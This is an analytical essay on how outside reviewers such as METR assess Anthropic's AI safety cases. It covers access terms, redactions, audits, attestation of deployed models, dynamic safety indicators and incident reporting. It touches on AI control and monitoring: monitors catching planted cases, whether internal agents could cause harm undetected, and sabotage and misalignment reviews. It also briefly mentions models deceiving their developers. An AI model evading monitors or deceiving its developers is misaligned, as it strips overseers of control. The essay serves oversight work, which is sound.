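To judge a review, readers need to know the terms on which the reviewer worked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of disclosing them, although Anthropic redacted much of the assessment's evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the staffing and payment, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data.

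| What to disclose | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Access | Internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information. |
| Time | 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis |
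| The developer's control over the text | Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so, and whether findings depended on what was missing. |
| Disagreements | METR's team remained divided, but most of those involved thought progress was about twice as fast as before. |

The time totals about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. A reviewer with three days can find gaps in an argument but can't do much to check the evidence for it.

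A reviewer who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep that company happy. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for this work. Donors pay for it instead, and METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

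Donations don't remove every conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. A group that studies unreleased models can hardly avoid some operational dependence, because it needs companies to give it access. It may reasonably worry about losing that access if it publishes a harsh report. Readers can check whether the reviewer has published harsh reports before and been invited back, though they can't measure the worry itself.

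The disclosure about redactions can be a single sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. An outsider who reads that statement knows that the public text contains nearly everything METR's conclusions depend on. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

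### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports often enough for readers to compare the terms and the results.

| Subject of the review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic cut | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 pilot report | The unredacted report, internal materials, written answers and interviews | Passages that METR could read and comment on | Agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage |
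| Automated research, in the February 2026 report | The report and some non-public evidence | No marked redactions for METR to judge | The report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
| Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only | Nothing from the review, though it could have blocked the whole of it | Low risk, but doubts about the method |
| The acceleration of research, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Progress about twice as fast as before |

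For the pilot, METR also read an unredacted draft of the review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, so it could see what people inside the company had objected to. Reading internal objections is one of the better ways to look for contrary evidence.

The review of the February report shows that a document without redactions can still withhold a lot of information. METR found that the section on automated research relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and that Anthropic had only summarised the survey's results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. From what it could see, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

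That review has an original and an updated version, and METR (2026) recommends the original because it covers the report as METR first received it. This is sensible because if a developer could revise its report after reading the criticism, and only the updated review remained public, readers would not know how good the first version of the report was.

The October review was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say they worked solely from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

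A developer that can veto publication can mislead readers without editing any review. If it commissions four reviews and blocks two damning ones, the public sees two honest, favourable reviews and draws the wrong conclusion. The October review deserves more trust than a favourable review under the same terms would, because it criticised Anthropic's methodology and Anthropic let it appear.

### When the evidence is missing

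METR had far more access in November than in October, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but cut most of the material behind them, including the detailed description of the data METR received. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

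The published evidence supports a much wider range of conclusions than METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The published numbers aren't enough to change the mind of a reader who prefers 1.4, because most of the evidence that persuaded METR's staff is in the part Anthropic removed.

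Some indirect evidence suggests that the redacted material is persuasive. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. People who change their minds after seeing secret data are a little more convincing than people whose secret data confirmed what they already thought. Their change of mind is still a poor substitute for the data, especially as METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR itself complains that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

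Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was describing. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision and says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

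The roadmap argument is serious, because a list of the techniques that doubled a leading developer's progress would help every other developer, including careless ones. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic made them while preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed for safety alone. Anthropic could help by labelling each redaction with its reason, as the state laws require for the documents they cover.

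Anthropic could also let somebody with public authority read the full version. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it. Members of Congress don't compete with Anthropic, and they could then at least ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should aim to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that the public can evaluate the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was tough or friendly. She adds that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward.

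Cotra also doubts that outsiders should be "verifying" claims at this stage, because she thinks companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants reviewers to choose their own questions and look for new evidence. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes some work of this kind, such as studying, regardless of a developer's claims, whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. Developers can give reviewers something to check by making the claims in a safety case specific enough to be proved false, such as "our monitors caught 90 of 100 planted cases in October" rather than "our monitoring is robust."

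### Reviewers inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. McCandlish says the work behind the November assessment began well before this arrangement and was separate from it.

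Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | Roughly an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers. Outsiders need an expert's opinion most on this chapter because it has the strongest safety grounds for redaction, but its reviewer has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Until Anthropic expands them, SecureBio should state prominently that Anthropic had to approve its review.

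Reviewers who work on site at the company can notice problems that nobody would have put in a report, such as an understaffed monitoring team. They can also see whether a practice described in the safety case continues after the review ends. However, they may become less critical as they get used to the company's way of thinking and come to like its staff. Rotating reviewers would help, as would having the results read by a second group that has no contact with the staff.

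CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish when negotiating the terms, because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR published its own proposals for such work the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Companies still choose their reviewers and will probably avoid the ones they fear most.

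The fear of leaks has some basis, because a reviewer with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026. METR says that attackers stole a key to models that were already public and later probed its systems, and that it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can fairly ask a reviewer for good security before handing over the full text. The public should be told about the reviewer's breaches as well as the developer's.

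### Government testers and compulsory audits

Government institutes have some advantages over private reviewers. Their staff can hold security clearances, which lets them compare a developer's threat scenarios with classified intelligence. Their salaries also don't depend on donations or a particular company's goodwill. The British and American institutes have tested several developers' models and safeguards before release.

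Outside testers can test only what developers give them. In September 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the UK's AISI. There can be harmless reasons for that, such as a small update or a shortage of testers, but when a system card doesn't mention AISI, readers can't tell whether the institute declined, ran out of time or was never asked. A safety case should list the outside testers the developer approached and explain why any from the previous model are missing.

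Companies that sign Europe's Code of Practice agree to have independent external evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In the United States, Anthropic and other companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with external auditors or evaluators, but nobody can enforce that promise.

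State legislators have started to write audits into law. Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties for frontier developers, and California has a law on AI auditors. How much such laws help readers of a safety case will depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks compliance asks whether the company did what its safety framework promises, so a company can pass with a bad framework. For example, a developer that promises to test its classifier once a year on its main product, and does so, passes even if 50,000 contractors use a route that has no classifier.

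In an audit of adequacy, auditors judge whether the mitigations are good enough. This is much more valuable than a compliance audit, but much harder to legislate for. Financial auditors can apply accounting standards that took decades to develop. Frontier AI has no comparable standards, so two competent auditors could read the same case and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A compliance audit is still worth having because it can establish basic facts that a safety case depends on, such as whether the tests took place on the dates stated and whether anyone overruled the safety team. But developers shouldn't be allowed to describe a compliance audit as proof that the model is safe.

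### Proving that the tested system is the one in use

A reviewer may spend weeks on a model and its safeguards, only for the developer to deploy a slightly different version, perhaps with the model compressed to save money or a classifier loosened because it annoyed customers. Such differences also occur in simpler products. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the answers of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with those of Meta's original files, and found that 11 differed by more than chance would explain.

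That kind of comparison works from outside, but it can only detect differences in the answers, and only if the tester has the original to compare with. Several researchers have proposed a stronger, cryptographic form of proof. It works roughly like this:

1. During the review, software computes a hash of the model files, the classifiers and the settings. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the input.
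2. The developer prints the hash in the public safety case. Nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
3. In use, the model runs in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't normally look into or alter. The chip computes the hash of whatever it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. A customer's software or an inspector checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, the tested system is the one that is running.

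*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running the tests inside the enclave too, so that the developer never sees the auditor's questions and the auditor never sees the model. Its prototype uses a Llama model far smaller than the frontier models discussed here.

Besides scale, frequent updates are a difficulty. A developer that repairs its classifiers every day will produce a new hash every day, so the reviewer has to decide which changes need a new test. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also extracted secrets from enclaves. The developer or its cloud provider always has such access, so the method is better at detecting carelessness than fraud.

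Matching hashes might not have caught Anthropic's contractor gap. The flag that stopped the classifiers from blocking was attached to the contractors' requests, so the model, the classifier and the server settings could all have been exactly the ones the testers attacked, and the hashes would have matched for eleven months. A developer using this kind of proof has to include the code that decides which requests are exempt, and the reviewer has to test what happens to exempt requests.

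### Keeping the case current

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a system goes into use and rarely need to change it much afterwards. Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that frontier AI changes too quickly for this, and that revising the whole case by hand each time would be slow and expensive. They borrow two ideas from self-driving cars. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a limit, that shows whether a claim still holds. A checkable safety argument links the claims, the evidence and the current state of the system so that software can detect when they are no longer consistent. The software shows the developer which claims need attention, and people decide what to do. The paper demonstrates this on a template for offensive cyber capabilities.

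For the pathogen example, with its limit of 50 expected deaths a year, the indicators could look like this. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | When the claim lapses | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards run on all 14 routes | A daily test message on each route | A message gets an answer, or a route returns no result | Close the route within an hour |
| The safeguards stop 95% of the uplift | A monthly red-team exercise | Testers get more than 5% as much help as the unprotected model gives | Publish a new estimate within a week, and restrict access the same day if the figure is above 27% |
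| Twenty groups try each year | An annual government briefing | The briefing gives a higher number | Publish a new estimate within 30 days |
| The case describes the model in use | A hash of the model and its settings | The hash changes without a matching test report | Go back to the tested version until there is one |

The row on uplift has two limits because a claim can be false without making the decision wrong. If testers get 10% as much help, the 95% claim has failed and the developer has to correct it, but the risk is only 18 expected deaths a year (180 × 0.1). At about 28%, the risk reaches 50 expected deaths a year and the argument for deployment has failed too. A developer that sets both limits in advance will find it harder to treat a failure of that argument as just a claim that needs correcting.

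Missing data has to count as a failure, because otherwise a route that records nothing, like Anthropic's contractor route, would pass. A more general weakness is that the method can only monitor claims that somebody wrote down. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the original argument right matters most, particularly for the most severe risks.

Whatever the indicators show, the whole case should be reviewed after events such as a new model or tool, a serious incident at another developer, a published jailbreak or a change in what rivals sell. With some exceptions, companies that sign the EU code update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing seems to have happened. They update it sooner if they have reason to think the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

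### Incident reports and withdrawn claims

The law already sets deadlines for reporting the worst incidents:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model files, ten for a death |

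These reports go to officials, so a published safety case can stay wrong for months after a regulator learns of the error. The definitions of a reportable incident are also narrow. California's covers certain events that cause death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways. Eleven months without classifiers, with no known victim, probably wouldn't have counted. For a safety case, the trigger should be a claim turning out to be false, whether or not anyone was hurt.

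The developer can post an "under review" notice next to the affected claim the same day and add the cause later. If it waits until it understands everything, customers will keep relying on the claim.

A withdrawn claim should stay visible, struck through, with a dated note beside it. If the developer quietly replaces the sentence, readers of the old version won't know that anything has changed, and readers of the new one won't know that the developer was ever wrong. The note needs the period during which the claim was false, the cause, and every other claim or estimate that depended on it. Here is one for the pathogen example, again with invented details:

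> ~~The safeguards cover all traffic.~~ We withdrew this claim on 12 November. A software update had switched off the classifier from 9 to 11 November on a route that carried 4% of our traffic. Our estimate of 9 expected deaths a year depended on this claim, and the correct figure for those three days was about 16 a year. We have closed the route. We are searching its records for biological requests and will publish the result by 12 December.

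The estimate uses the same formula as before: 180 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.95) = 15.8. Readers can check it, and they can ask why if there is no result by the end of 12 December.

Anthropic did some of this well when it disclosed its fourth breach. It explained that it had missed the breach in July because it relied on an automated search so it could disclose quickly. The February rating of the model involved also needs a note on the page where people will look it up.

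When a case changes, an outside endorsement of it may no longer apply. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It listed the differences between its two reviews and promised another if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinion. A developer that quotes a reviewer should give the date of the version the reviewer read, and remove the quotation if the reviewer hasn't seen the current version.
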